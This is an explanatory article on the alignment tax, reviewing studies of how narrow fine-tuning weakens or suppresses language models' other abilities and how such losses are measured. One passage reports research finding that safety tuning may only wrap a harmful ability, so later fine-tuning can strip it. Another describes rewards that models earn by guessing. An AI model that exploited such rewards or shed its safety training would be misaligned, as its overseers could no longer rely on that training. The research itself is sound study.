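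Even a lead of several points can depend on how the test was run. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. But Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard left out nine tasks where a fallback model was used.

When two models have similar scores, cost may be a better basis for choosing between them than the scores. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, at about a fifth of the cost per task.

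## Does training on multiple-choice questions damage other abilities?

Training a model only on multiple-choice questions can make it worse at tasks that require written answers. One 7-billion-parameter model's scores fell to zero on some written tests. Gentler training lowered a 9-billion-parameter model's score by about two points on fill-in-the-blank questions but did not lower it on open-ended ones. Training on short answers or lists can do similar damage, so the main cause is probably narrow training rather than multiple choice itself.

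### The 2023 experiment with Llama 2

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*, studied what happens when benchmark material gets into a model's training data. They gave further training to four base models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. In one version of the experiment, the models trained only on the practice questions that come with MMLU, the same set that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues later used to give every model equal practice. The largest model, Llama 2 7B, changed like this:

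| Test | What the model has to do | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Choose one of four options | 42.95% | 51.61% |
| C3 | Choose the answer to a question about a Chinese dialogue | 37.72% | 78.10% |
| GSM8K | Work out a school mathematics problem and write the answer | 12.96% | 2.43% |
| CoQA | Read a passage and some questions and answers about it, then write the next answer | 25.88% | 0.00% |
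| CMRC 2018 | Write the answer to a question about a Chinese passage | 8.98% | 0.00% |

Llama 2 had seen very little Chinese, and the practice questions were in English. Yet after training, its score more than doubled on the Chinese test where it could choose an option and fell to zero on the one where it had to write. A habit of answering with an option can explain both results, but a change in how well the model understood Chinese can't. This habit is format specialisation, a fine-tuned model's tendency to give the kind of output it was trained to give, even on tasks that call for another kind.

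GSM8K and CoQA scores fell in all four models, and three ended below 1% on CoQA. Llama 2 also lost nearly 11 points on ARC-Easy, even though some of the practice questions come from ARC. ARC normally uses cloze scoring, so the score may have dropped because practice at answering with letters made the model worse at judging the text of the answers.

Zhou and colleagues then added the training questions of all their other benchmarks. In Llama 2, the losses on GSM8K and CoQA turned into gains (to 23.88% and 57.70%), probably because the model was now practising those tasks too. The extra practice didn't rescue every model. Phi-1.5, with 1.3 billion parameters, still scored only 14.94% on GSM8K, down from 28.51% originally, and 7.27% on CoQA, down from 31.57%. To look for side effects, the researchers used three tests that the larger mixture did not cover:

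- LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage.
- XSum asks for a summary of a news article. The score, ROUGE-L, measures how much wording the summary shares with a reference summary.
- HumanEval asks for short programs. A model gets ten attempts at each problem and needs one that passes the tests.

They also gave the original model and the specially trained one the same instruction tuning, to see how much would come back.

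| Llama 2 7B | Original | After benchmark training | Original, then instruction tuning | Benchmark training, then instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 68.20 | 61.00 | 60.30 | 53.60 |
| XSum | 8.67 | 0.25 | 8.64 | 8.55 |
| HumanEval | 26.83 | 8.54 | 28.66 | 20.73 |

Summarising came back almost completely. In programming, the gap between the two models shrank from 18.3 points to 7.9. On LAMBADA it hardly changed, and the instruction tuning itself cost both models more than seven points. (Whether the missing abilities were erased or only suppressed is a separate question.)

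These three losses are weaker evidence about multiple-choice training than the first experiment, because the larger mixture also contained written answers. Both experiments are close to a worst case, since the models trained only on benchmark questions, and Zhou and colleagues call the set-up extreme. Developers normally mix such questions with other material, as Mancelle-3B's developers did.

### One question, four formats

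A better test would ask the same questions in several formats, so that a difference in score can't come from a difference in subject. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, did this with 11,842 questions from six English and Chinese benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA. They kept only questions that make sense without their options, and had language models rewrite each one. The question about ocean tides would become:

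- **Multiple choice:** the original question with its four options
- **True or false:** "The Moon's gravity is the main cause of ocean tides."
- **Fill in the blank:** "The main cause of ocean tides is ____."
- **Open-ended:** "What mainly causes ocean tides?"

Each question had three wordings in each format, and a model counted as solving the question in that format if it got at least two of the three right. People who checked a sample of the rewrites judged that 97.8% kept the meaning and 91.7% kept the answer.

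Liu and colleagues measure pass@4, the share of questions a model solves in at least one of four formats, and pass^4, the share it solves in all four. Dividing pass^4 by pass@4 gives cross-format robustness, the chance that a model can solve a question in every format if it can solve it in at least one. Before training, GLM4-9B, an open model, had a pass@4 of 76.7%, a pass^4 of 12.1% and a cross-format robustness of 0.158.

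Guessing inflates the first number, pass@4. Under the two-out-of-three rule, random guessing solves half of the true-or-false questions and 16% of the four-option ones, so guessing alone would give a pass@4 of about 58%. It raises pass^4 much less, because a model can't easily guess the answer to a fill-in-the-blank or open question.

The researchers then trained copies of GLM4-9B on different versions of the same questions. One copy got only multiple choice. A second got a random 30% of the questions in all four formats and the rest as multiple choice, with the same total number of examples as the first. A third got every question in all four formats, which took about twice as many examples.

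| GLM4-9B | Before training | Multiple choice only | 30% in all formats | 100% in all formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 47.7% | 53.2% | 51.6% | 52.7% |
| True or false | 62.6% | 63.5% | 73.9% | 77.5% |
| Fill in the blank | 24.8% | 22.6% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Open-ended | 26.6% | 26.6% | 30.7% | 34.2% |
| pass@4 | 76.7% | 81.6% | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| pass^4 | 12.1% | 12.1% | 17.0% | 19.6% |
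| Robustness | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.188 | 0.213 |

Multiple-choice training raised the multiple-choice score by 5.5 points, but almost none of that gain carried over to the other formats. The only loss was 2.2 points on fill-in-the-blank questions. Liu and colleagues also report a drop in robustness, the ratio of questions solved in all four formats to questions solved in at least one. This drop isn't a loss of ability, because the model solved as many questions in all four formats as before and more in at least one.

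Mixed training raised the scores in all four formats. The 30% mixture had no more examples than the copy trained only on multiple choice, so the gain came from the variety of formats rather than from extra examples. In Llama-3.1-8B, putting 10% of the questions into all four formats raised pass^4 from 6.7% to 11.6%, while training on multiple choice alone raised it only to 6.8%.

Some of this improvement must come from practice with the test's formats, so Liu and colleagues also tried BIG-Bench Hard, an existing collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The effects there were much smaller. GLM4-9B's open-ended score was 23.4% before training, 22.3% after training on multiple choice only and 24.6% after training on every format. Multiple-choice training gave the best scores on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, and the 30% mixture made true-or-false answers slightly worse. The open-ended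 results agree with the main experiment, but differences of about one point would be weak evidence on their own.

A larger model, GLM4-32B, had a robustness of 0.289 before this training, well above the 0.213 that the smaller model reached after training on every question in every format. Full mixed training still raised GLM4-32B's pass^4 from 26.0% to 31.1%. But the comparison includes no 32B copy trained only on multiple choice, so it doesn't show whether a larger model would avoid the small loss on fill-in-the-blank questions.

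### When reinforcement learning rewards the right option

Multiple choice is convenient for reinforcement learning because a program can check the answer and give the reward. But the model also earns the reward when it guesses correctly or eliminates obviously wrong options. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) reports that the teams behind two reasoning models, Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5, therefore discarded multiple-choice questions or made them open-ended. The paper argues for keeping the format but using wrong options that are harder to rule out, which models can write themselves.

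Rewarding a model for choosing the right option doesn't necessarily harm its written answers. In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical exam questions and tested them in three formats. They also tested AlphaMed, which another team had made from the same model by rewarding correct options. A language model marked the short answers and ranked lists of possible answers.

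| Training | Multiple choice | Short answer | Ranked list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on multiple choice | 39.3% | 46.3% | 40.1% |
| AlphaMed | 40.5% | 9.5% | 19.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on short answers | 36.8% | 25.2% | 3.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on multiple choice | 39.6% | 48.0% | 57.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on lists | 10.7% | 1.2% | 48.9% |

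Short answers improved slightly after the researchers' own reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions, whereas AlphaMed's were far worse. The reward alone can't explain that difference. AlphaMed also still had some short-answer ability, since its score rose to 24.5% when the prompt told it to reason step by step.

The worst damage in the table came from training on lists. That model kept writing lists even when the prompt asked for something else, and the marking program couldn't find an answer in them. Reinforcement learning on short answers made short answers themselves worse. By contrast, the model fine-tuned on multiple choice did well everywhere, perhaps because its training examples included full reasoning by a stronger model and not just a letter. (Its list score is flattering, though. Its lists averaged 142 items, many of them repeats, and a long list has more chances to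 include the right answer.)

The multiple-choice gains are less impressive than they look. The score of 13.4% before training suggests that the marking program couldn't read many of the replies, and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 31.2%. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) gives an example in which a base model answered a science question with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while its successor after reinforcement learning put the letter B in a box. Both were right, but a program that looks only for boxed answers would give the point only to the second model. The same fault could make a change in answer format look like a loss of ability.

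In audio models, little of the gain from multiple-choice training may carry over to questions without options. In *What Does LALM Post-training Learn?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two models that accept both sound and text on 10,446 multiple-choice questions about recordings. The largest gain was 14.8 points on MMAU, a test of audio understanding. When silence replaced the recordings, the trained model still beat the untrained one by 11.2 points. Part of the improvement came from following the format, as the share of answers that weren't among the options fell from 17.2% to 7.6%. When the researchers removed the options, very little of the gain remained. The training failed to teach a general skill, but that isn't evidence that it damaged existing ones.

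Training can do more damage when it has no answer key and instead rewards a model for agreeing with its own most common answer, as Wang and Heckel's method does. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) tested this approach on the same questions with and without options. Accuracy rose steadily without options, but with four options it rose at first and then collapsed.

The difference comes from how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose a model is right in 35% of its attempts. If it writes freely, its mistakes are spread over many different answers, so the right one is probably still the most common. With four options, its mistakes are spread over only three. If 40% of all attempts land on one wrong option, training rewards that option as the most common answer and makes the error more frequent. A correct answer key would prevent this, so the collapse isn't evidence against multiple-choice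 rewards in general.

Developers can also use multiple-choice rewards to train models for open-ended work, where a program usually can't check the answer. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) turns open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions, which a program can check.

### Does the damage stay within the trained format?

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) compared two kinds of narrow training on a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B. One copy learned to answer multiple-choice opinion questions in the same proportions as people in US surveys. The other learned to give short open answers to questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as naming something people read besides books.

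The copy trained to answer opinion questions with letters got worse at MMLU, which is also answered with letters, on almost all of the 15 topics Jo displayed. Its replies to eight ordinary prompts, such as a request for a story, looked the same as before, though a test this small could easily miss a small loss. The *Family Feud* copy, trained on short text, got better at MMLU but worse at longer writing. It broke off about one story in three and told jokes without a punchline. Jo's explanation for its shorter replies is that the model had learned to stop after a few words.

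Training on multiple-choice questions can also change free-text answers. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) trained models to give one-sided answers to two-option questions, then asked them to answer in their own words. The free-text answers became one-sided too, although the models had never trained on a free-text answer. On a seven-point scale of opinion, they ended about 70% of the way from a balanced position to the extreme.

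The researchers also measured steerability, a model's ability to take the opposite side when the prompt calls for it. It fell from 88% to 0.9% in multiple choice, and fell much less in free text. Here the content of the training carried over to written answers more than the loss of steerability did.

Training in one format can transfer poorly to another even when it involves no multiple-choice options. In *SATQuest* (2025), by Zhao, Li and colleagues, reinforcement learning on logic puzzles in mathematical notation did little to improve performance on the same puzzles in other notations.

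### Model size and training settings

Larger models might have enough capacity to learn a narrow task without losing older skills. Oh and Gobet (2026) partly test this in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained base models of several sizes to predict what people did in 160 psychology experiments, such as which key a participant would press next. The training resembles multiple choice because many of the responses are choices from a short list, but the material contains no exam questions, and the target is what a person chose rather than a correct answer.

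The table gives the change in two written tests, in points out of 100:

| Base model | GSM8K | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | −25 | −11 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −15 | −3 |
| Qwen3 4B | −5 | −2 |
| Qwen3 8B | −17 | −1 |
| Qwen3 14B | −12 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −5 | −7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | −5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −10 | −3 |

Oh and Gobet suggest that larger models can accommodate both sets of abilities. The CoQA results fit that explanation, since the drop in score shrinks with model size in both families. But on GSM8K, the 8B and 14B Qwen models lost more than the 4B one, and the largest Llama lost more than the smaller two, which doesn't fit.

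A weak model's score has less room to fall. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, training on all the benchmarks cut the number of HumanEval problems that Llama 2 7B solved from 44 to 14, out of 164. GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion parameters, could barely program before this training, so its change from four solved problems to five isn't evidence that it resisted the damage.

The training settings may matter more than size, at least in this range. The learning rate controls how far each step of training changes a model. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that forgetting becomes catastrophic above a certain learning rate, and that most of the loss appears on tests where the model has to write something, such as code or mathematics. With suitable settings, models, including one with 14 billion parameters, learned the new task about as well and forgot little or nothing. However, even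 with an extra pass through the data, low learning rates didn't fully match the gains from higher ones.

This helps explain why the results for multiple choice vary so much. Liu and colleagues used a very low learning rate and a single pass through the data, and the largest loss they found in any format was 2.2 points. Their result shows that multiple-choice training can be nearly harmless, but it would be weak evidence about training with higher learning rates or more passes.

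Narrow training can cause severe losses in newer models too. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning on specialised tasks cut scores for general abilities by an average of 33.2 points. After training on nutrition, the rate at which Qwen3-8B acknowledged that a question wasn't about food fell from 99.6% to 10.7%. This wasn't multiple-choice training, but the drop is as severe as any in the 2023 experiment.

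There is much less evidence about the most capable models. Among models of published size in these multiple-choice training experiments, the largest has 32 billion parameters, and it was not trained on multiple-choice questions alone. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* applied its one-sided training to GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial OpenAI model of undisclosed size. The model's ability to argue the other side in free text stayed high through most of the training and declined only at the last two checkpoints.

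## Are the weakened abilities erased or only suppressed?

Fine-tuning can suppress an ability long before erasing it. In several experiments on small models, an old ability disappeared from the models' answers early in fine-tuning, but brief retraining or a small edit to the weights restored it. Longer fine-tuning did lasting damage. Llama 2's partial recovery after instruction tuning could reflect a mixture of suppression and lasting damage.

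### Three ways to lose an ability

A network stores all its abilities in the same weights, and each training step adjusts those weights to reduce the error on the current examples. If the examples contain no French, the adjustment does not account for any damage to the model's French. Enough steps can overwrite the weights that French depends on, and the model then has to learn it again.

Format specialisation may change a model's output habits but leave its knowledge intact. A model trained to answer "True" or "False" might reply "True" when asked for the capital of France, even though its weights still link France with Paris.

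An ability is still intact if the model does the old calculation internally but a small amount of new processing alters or blocks the result. An output habit may be a change of this kind.

If training has overwritten an ability, the model should need about as much practice to relearn it as a model that never had it. A suppressed ability should come back much faster.

### A model that answered trivia questions with "True"

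*Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) gives the classic example of an output habit. They fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a Google model with 13 billion parameters, on RTE, a task in which the model answers "True" or "False" depending on whether one sentence follows from another. During training, they also tested it on trivia questions, with one worked example in the prompt. After 300 steps, 90% of its trivia answers were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, it also gave one of those two answers to more than 99% of requests for a German translation.

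To find out what the model was learning at that point, the researchers shuffled the labels in a copy of the training data. The model could learn from this copy to say "True" or "False", but not when to say which. At the start of training, the real and shuffled data pushed the weights in almost the same direction (a cosine similarity near 1, where 1 means identical). After 400 steps the similarity had fallen to about 0.2, so the model had learned the form of the answer first and the task itself later.

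Their remedy, ProMoT, separates the two kinds of learning:

1. Freeze the model and train a "soft prompt", a short series of adjustable numbers placed before the input. The soft prompt absorbs most of the answer format.
2. Freeze the soft prompt, leave it in place and train the model. Since the prompt already supplies the format, the model's own weights have less need to learn it.

Afterwards, the user keeps the soft prompt for true-or-false questions and removes it for everything else. The table shows scores out of 100, with a different measure for each kind of task:

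| Task | Original mT5 | Ordinary fine-tuning | Two-stage tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (the trained task) | 47.7 | 92.1 | 92.8 |
| TriviaQA | 17.6 | 0.2 | 17.6 |
| XSum (summarising) | 6.4 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| English–German translation | 4.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

Training the soft prompt and the model at the same time left the TriviaQA score below 1, so the two separate stages were essential.

The experiment shows that a model can learn the true-or-false task without losing its ability to answer trivia questions. It doesn't show that the ordinary fine-tuned model still had that ability, because ProMoT keeps the habit from forming but doesn't repair a model that already has it.

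The same problem affects newer models. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three small instruction-tuned models on short answers to factual questions. Scores on four tests that require written answers fell by 35 points on average, while the score on MMLU, which is scored from the probabilities the model gives each answer option, fell by 0.4. The typical reply to an instruction-following prompt shrank from 190 words to 20. Asked for an all-lowercase letter urging a friend to vote, one model wrote only "Please go and vote in the upcoming election."

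The steady MMLU score suggests that the models kept their knowledge. It is weaker evidence that they could still work through a long mathematics problem, because MMLU scored this way doesn't require them to write out their steps.

### Old abilities behind a thin "wrapper"

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) looked for intact abilities inside small models built for the purpose. One model first learned to count how often a chosen letter, most often *a*, appeared in a string. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count *b*, using strings that usually contained one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get most answers right by counting *a* and adding one. Jain and colleagues call this kind of added step a wrapper.

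Removing just 5–15 neurons made the model better at counting *a*s again and worse at the new task. Deleting neurons could hardly have taught it to count, so the ability must still have been there. A simple classifier could also predict the number of *a*s from the model's internal activity.

A further experiment used models that write children's stories, a task closer to ordinary language. One model had seen plot twists in pre-training and was then fine-tuned to avoid them, after which 12% of its stories included a twist. Thirty steps of retraining on stories with twists raised that to 56%. A control model that had seen no twists in pre-training also began at 12%, but reached only 31% in the same number of steps. The control had caught up by 3,000 steps, so the evidence for suppression is the first model's faster early relearning.

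These experiments may make wrappers look more common than they are, because the counting task had a built-in shortcut and the clearest results came from low learning rates. According to *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), the idea that safety training changes a model's outputs but not its underlying representations is a hypothesis about particular models, not a settled explanation.

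### Suppression first, erosion later

Whether an ability survives can depend on how long training lasts. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar, then on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in their output. They could interpret those rules in a prompt for much longer, but eventually lost that ability too.

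The two kinds of loss responded differently to the learning rate, η. Suppression comes from updates that push the weights the same way at every step, so after *t* steps the weights have moved a distance of roughly η*t*. Luo and colleagues trace the later erosion to random differences between batches of training data. Random pushes partly cancel, so the distance grows only as η√*t*. The number of steps needed to move a distance *d* is therefore

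- *t* ≈ *d*/η for suppression
- *t* ≈ (*d*/η)² for erosion

Halving the learning rate doubles the time until suppression but quadruples the time until erosion. A lower learning rate therefore leaves a longer period in which the ability is hidden but recoverable.

The researchers saw a similar pattern in a small model trained on English and French and then on English alone. It stopped writing French well before 100 steps of English-only training. If French returned to the training data then, the model recovered it immediately. After about 100 steps, its internal processing of French began to break down, and it became much worse at relearning the language. In two larger models trained to write code, the researchers found this separation between lost output and internal breakdown only in some cases, so the results don't establish 100 steps as a general threshold.

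Forgotten facts can even come back without retraining on them. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open model, on new facts about invented people. Its recall of old facts collapsed, recovered as it learned the new ones, and then slowly declined. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) had earlier used "spurious forgetting" to mean drops in performance that don't reflect lost knowledge.

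Palit and colleagues propose that the new facts initially push the model's internal states in a shared direction, towards the new answers. This hides many old facts at once but leaves the differences between them mostly intact. To test this, they removed the strongest single direction from the update to each weight matrix, and most of the collapse disappeared. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

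The old facts about real products and their manufacturers never recovered during training, but the same edit restored most of them. Testing only the trained model's answers would have made those facts look permanently lost. But the edit didn't undo the slow decline, which came from changes specific to each fact.

### Why reinforcement learning usually forgets less

Supervised fine-tuning tends to damage other abilities more than reinforcement learning does. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on one task at a time with each method. For supervised fine-tuning, they used correct replies from a larger Llama model. The results are in percentage points:

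| Trained task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: average loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

A negative loss is a small improvement. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy data, meaning replies the model writes itself during training. Reinforcement learning makes some of these replies more likely and others less likely, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate text from another source. Supervised fine-tuning also caused little forgetting when the model wrote fresh training replies before each pass through the data, but replies written only once, before training began, didn't give the same protection.

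Researchers often measure how far training has moved a model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If *P* gives the original model's probability for each possible answer *y*, and *Q* gives the trained model's, then

KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*y*) ln( *P*(*y*) / *Q*(*y*) )

The sum runs over all possible answers. The result is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and large if the trained model rarely gives answers that the original gave often.

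Suppose a model can answer a question about Australia's capital in two ways, both correct:

| | "Canberra" | "It's Canberra" | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.026 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.36 |

The last figure is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) = 1.66 − 0.30. Because all three models are always right, reinforcement learning that rewards correctness creates little pressure to change the balance. Training on demonstrations that always say "It's Canberra" changes the model a lot without improving its accuracy.

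Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that this difference explains why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. Among the many ways to solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to reach one close to the original model. The KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71% in language models. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34–58% in the small network.

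The researchers also calculated which correct labels would change the small network's answers least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the choice of labels affects forgetting more than the choice of algorithm does, at least in that network.

Low KL divergence on a new task doesn't guarantee that old abilities are safe. *TMS* (2026) proves that a model's average score on a set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1, can't change by more than the average of √(2 × KL) on those prompts. This formula uses KL with the trained model first, so the example's 0.026 becomes 0.028 and the limit is about 24 points. The limit protects an arithmetic score only if KL is small on arithmetic prompts, but a developer training a model on chemistry may measure it only on chemistry. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*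 (2026) makes the same point about training penalties that keep KL low, which prevent forgetting only if the new data are close enough to the old.

Chen and colleagues found that the link didn't always hold. In a small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two models moved almost exactly the same distance by another measure, but one kept 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%.

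On-policy data may not be the main cause either, because supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning differ in many other ways. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, isolated this factor by training small models to imitate larger ones, using text written by either the small model or the large one. The learning rate affected scores on other tasks much more than which model wrote the text. At a low learning rate, average scores changed by at most 1.3 points, while at a rate five times higher they fell by 11.2–14.0 points.

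But low learning rates don't always solve the problem. In Chen and colleagues' supervised runs, a lower rate reduced forgetting, but the models never reached the same score on the new task, even with more training. The advantage of reinforcement learning over ordinary supervised fine-tuning is therefore well supported for small models, but researchers still dispute its cause.

KL divergence can't show whether an ability is erased or only suppressed, because it measures only how much a model's likely output has changed. When the bilingual model stopped writing French, its output changed drastically, but it could still recover the language immediately.

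### How to test for a suppressed ability

Before concluding that a model has lost an ability, a researcher should check that the marking program can still read its answers. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that its models kept almost everything they seemed to forget after fine-tuning in Greek, and that an apparent loss of common sense came from the answer format.

If the loss remains, three tests can help:

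| Test | If the ability returns | If it doesn't return |
|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt | The model still had the ability, but the old prompt no longer brought it out | Weak evidence of erasure, because another prompt might work |
| Add a few worked examples | The model still had the ability, unless the examples were enough to teach it | Weak evidence of erasure, because a strong habit can override the examples |
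| Retrain briefly | Part of the ability survived, if the model relearns faster than one that never had it | Good evidence of erasure, if the model relearns no faster than one that never had it |

The original model should get the same new prompt or examples. If a better prompt raises both models' scores by ten points, it hasn't recovered anything that fine-tuning took away.

Recovery can also be partial. Prompting the medical model AlphaMed to reason step by step restored some of its short-answer ability, but it remained well below its parent model. The prompt test can't show whether the ability it didn't regain was erased or only suppressed.

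Worked examples in a prompt can provide stronger evidence that an ability survived than that it is gone. The fine-tuned mT5 scored 0.1% on TriviaQA even with four examples in the prompt, but that score doesn't establish that it lost the knowledge, because answering "True" to a history question is a poor measure of what a model knows about history.

After retraining, the model needs to be tested on questions it hasn't just practised. Suppose a model seems to have forgotten 1,000 facts. If retraining it on 50 of them brings back most of the other 950, the model must still have stored those 950 facts, because the 50 examples didn't contain them. If only the 50 come back, the model may have learned them again.

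Whether an ability is erased or suppressed matters to developers because a suppressed one may need only a short round of training to restore. Users usually can't retrain the model, and they may not know that a different prompt would help. Someone who asks for a letter and gets one sentence has lost the use of the model's writing ability, even if the weights behind it are intact. A measure of the alignment tax should therefore test models with the prompts people actually use and count suppressed abilities as losses.

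Suppression is also a weakness when developers wanted to remove the ability. Jain and colleagues warn that if safety tuning only adds a wrapper around a harmful ability, later fine-tuning on an apparently unrelated task can remove the wrapper by accident.

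## How is the alignment tax measured?

Researchers usually measure the alignment tax by subtracting a model's score after alignment training from its score before. The result can change from a loss to a gain depending on which model they count as "before", how they ask the questions and how they mark the replies.

### The usual formula

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write the tax as

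tax = Φ(before) − Φ(after)

where Φ is the score on a set of general tests. A model that goes from 72% to 69% has a tax of 3 points, and one that goes from 72% to 74% has a tax of −2.

Some researchers count only losses. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the safety tax on reasoning as the drop in score, or zero if the score rises. This rule would bias an average over many tests upward. Suppose safety tuning has no effect, but random error typically moves each difference by 2 points in either direction. The plain differences average out to about zero, but counting gains as zero produces an average tax of 0.8 points from random error alone.

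Neither formula covers drawbacks that the tests don't measure. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for example, also counts the difficulty of adding a safety method to a developer's training process.

### Which model counts as "before"?

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* defines "before" as the pre-trained model, but its experiments start from versions of Qwen and Llama that already follow instructions. The choice matters a great deal, as these invented scores show:

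| Model | Score | Tax on the final model, measured from this one |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 58 | −9 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 68 | 1 |
| The same, with more helpfulness training | 70 | 3 |
| The same, with more helpfulness training and safety training (final model) | 67 | |

The tax is negative when measured from the base model because instruction tuning taught the model to answer test questions. When measured from the instruction-tuned model, the tax combines the loss in score from safety training with the gain from more helpfulness training. Only the comparison with the helpfulness-only model, which gives a tax of 3 points, isolates the effect of safety training, and only if both models had the same starting point and the same helpfulness data.

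*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) compares models trained on helpfulness only, on safety only and on both. It uses the helpfulness-only models as the baseline for how much safety the others gained. The same baseline would work for measuring any loss of ability. The order of training mattered, since models trained on helpfulness and then safety ended up much like models trained on safety alone.

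A safety-tuned model has still had more training than a helpfulness-only baseline, and extra training can cause forgetting regardless of what it teaches. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a study of how narrow fine-tuning spreads bad behaviour, handles a similar problem by training two copies under comparable conditions on different replies. To measure a safety tax, researchers could train the control copy on an equal number of ordinary requests.

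Developers often mix safety examples with reasoning examples, which can hide a cost. *SAVeR²* therefore also compares each mixed training step with a step on the reasoning examples alone. If reasoning examples alone would have raised the score by 2 points and the mixture raises it by 0.5, safety cost 1.5 points even though the score went up. The before-and-after formula would report no tax. For a small step, the cost is approximately

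−η⟨*g*ₛ, *g*ᵣ⟩

where η is the learning rate, and *g*ₛ and *g*ᵣ are the gradients for safety and reasoning, which determine how each kind of example changes the weights. The inner product ⟨*g*ₛ, *g*ᵣ⟩ is negative when the two changes conflict, and only then is there a cost.

A model that receives safety data from the start of pre-training has no "before" version, so it has to be compared with a separate model pre-trained without that data. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) includes some models of this kind. The paper reports little loss of ability and some improvement, which it attributes to the quality of its synthetic data. A control model trained on equally good text about other subjects would help separate the effect of safety content from the effect of better data.

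Most measurements also cover only one round of training, but developers may repeat RLHF many times, as *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RLHF* (2026) points out. A loss of half a point per round would be hard to detect in any one round but would add up to 3 points after six. The paper proposes an experiment to look for this build-up.

### How the prompt changes the result

Chat models are trained with a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. Base models normally get plain text. Comparing the two in their usual formats therefore varies both the model and the prompt.

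The chat template alone can affect accuracy. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), adding each model's own template lowered accuracy on 200 mathematics questions in all six models, with the rest of the prompt unchanged.

To separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of training, researchers can test the tuned model with both its own prompt and the base model's. Khalil and Mourad did this in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) with Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model. They asked for the area of 100 places, such as lakes, and accepted answers within 5%. The base model completed sentences like "The total area of Vygozero is" and got 88% right. The instruction-tuned version got 59% right with its chat template and 58% with the base model's prompt, so the chat template doesn't explain the gap.

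Khalil and Mourad conclude that the tuned model forgot facts. They have good evidence that tuning changed the model's recall, but a third kind of prompt might still recover some of those facts. They also chose the best wording for each model using the same 100 questions they scored it on, which makes all the scores a little too high. The comparison covers everything Google did to turn the base model into a chat model, so it doesn't measure the effect of safety training specifically.

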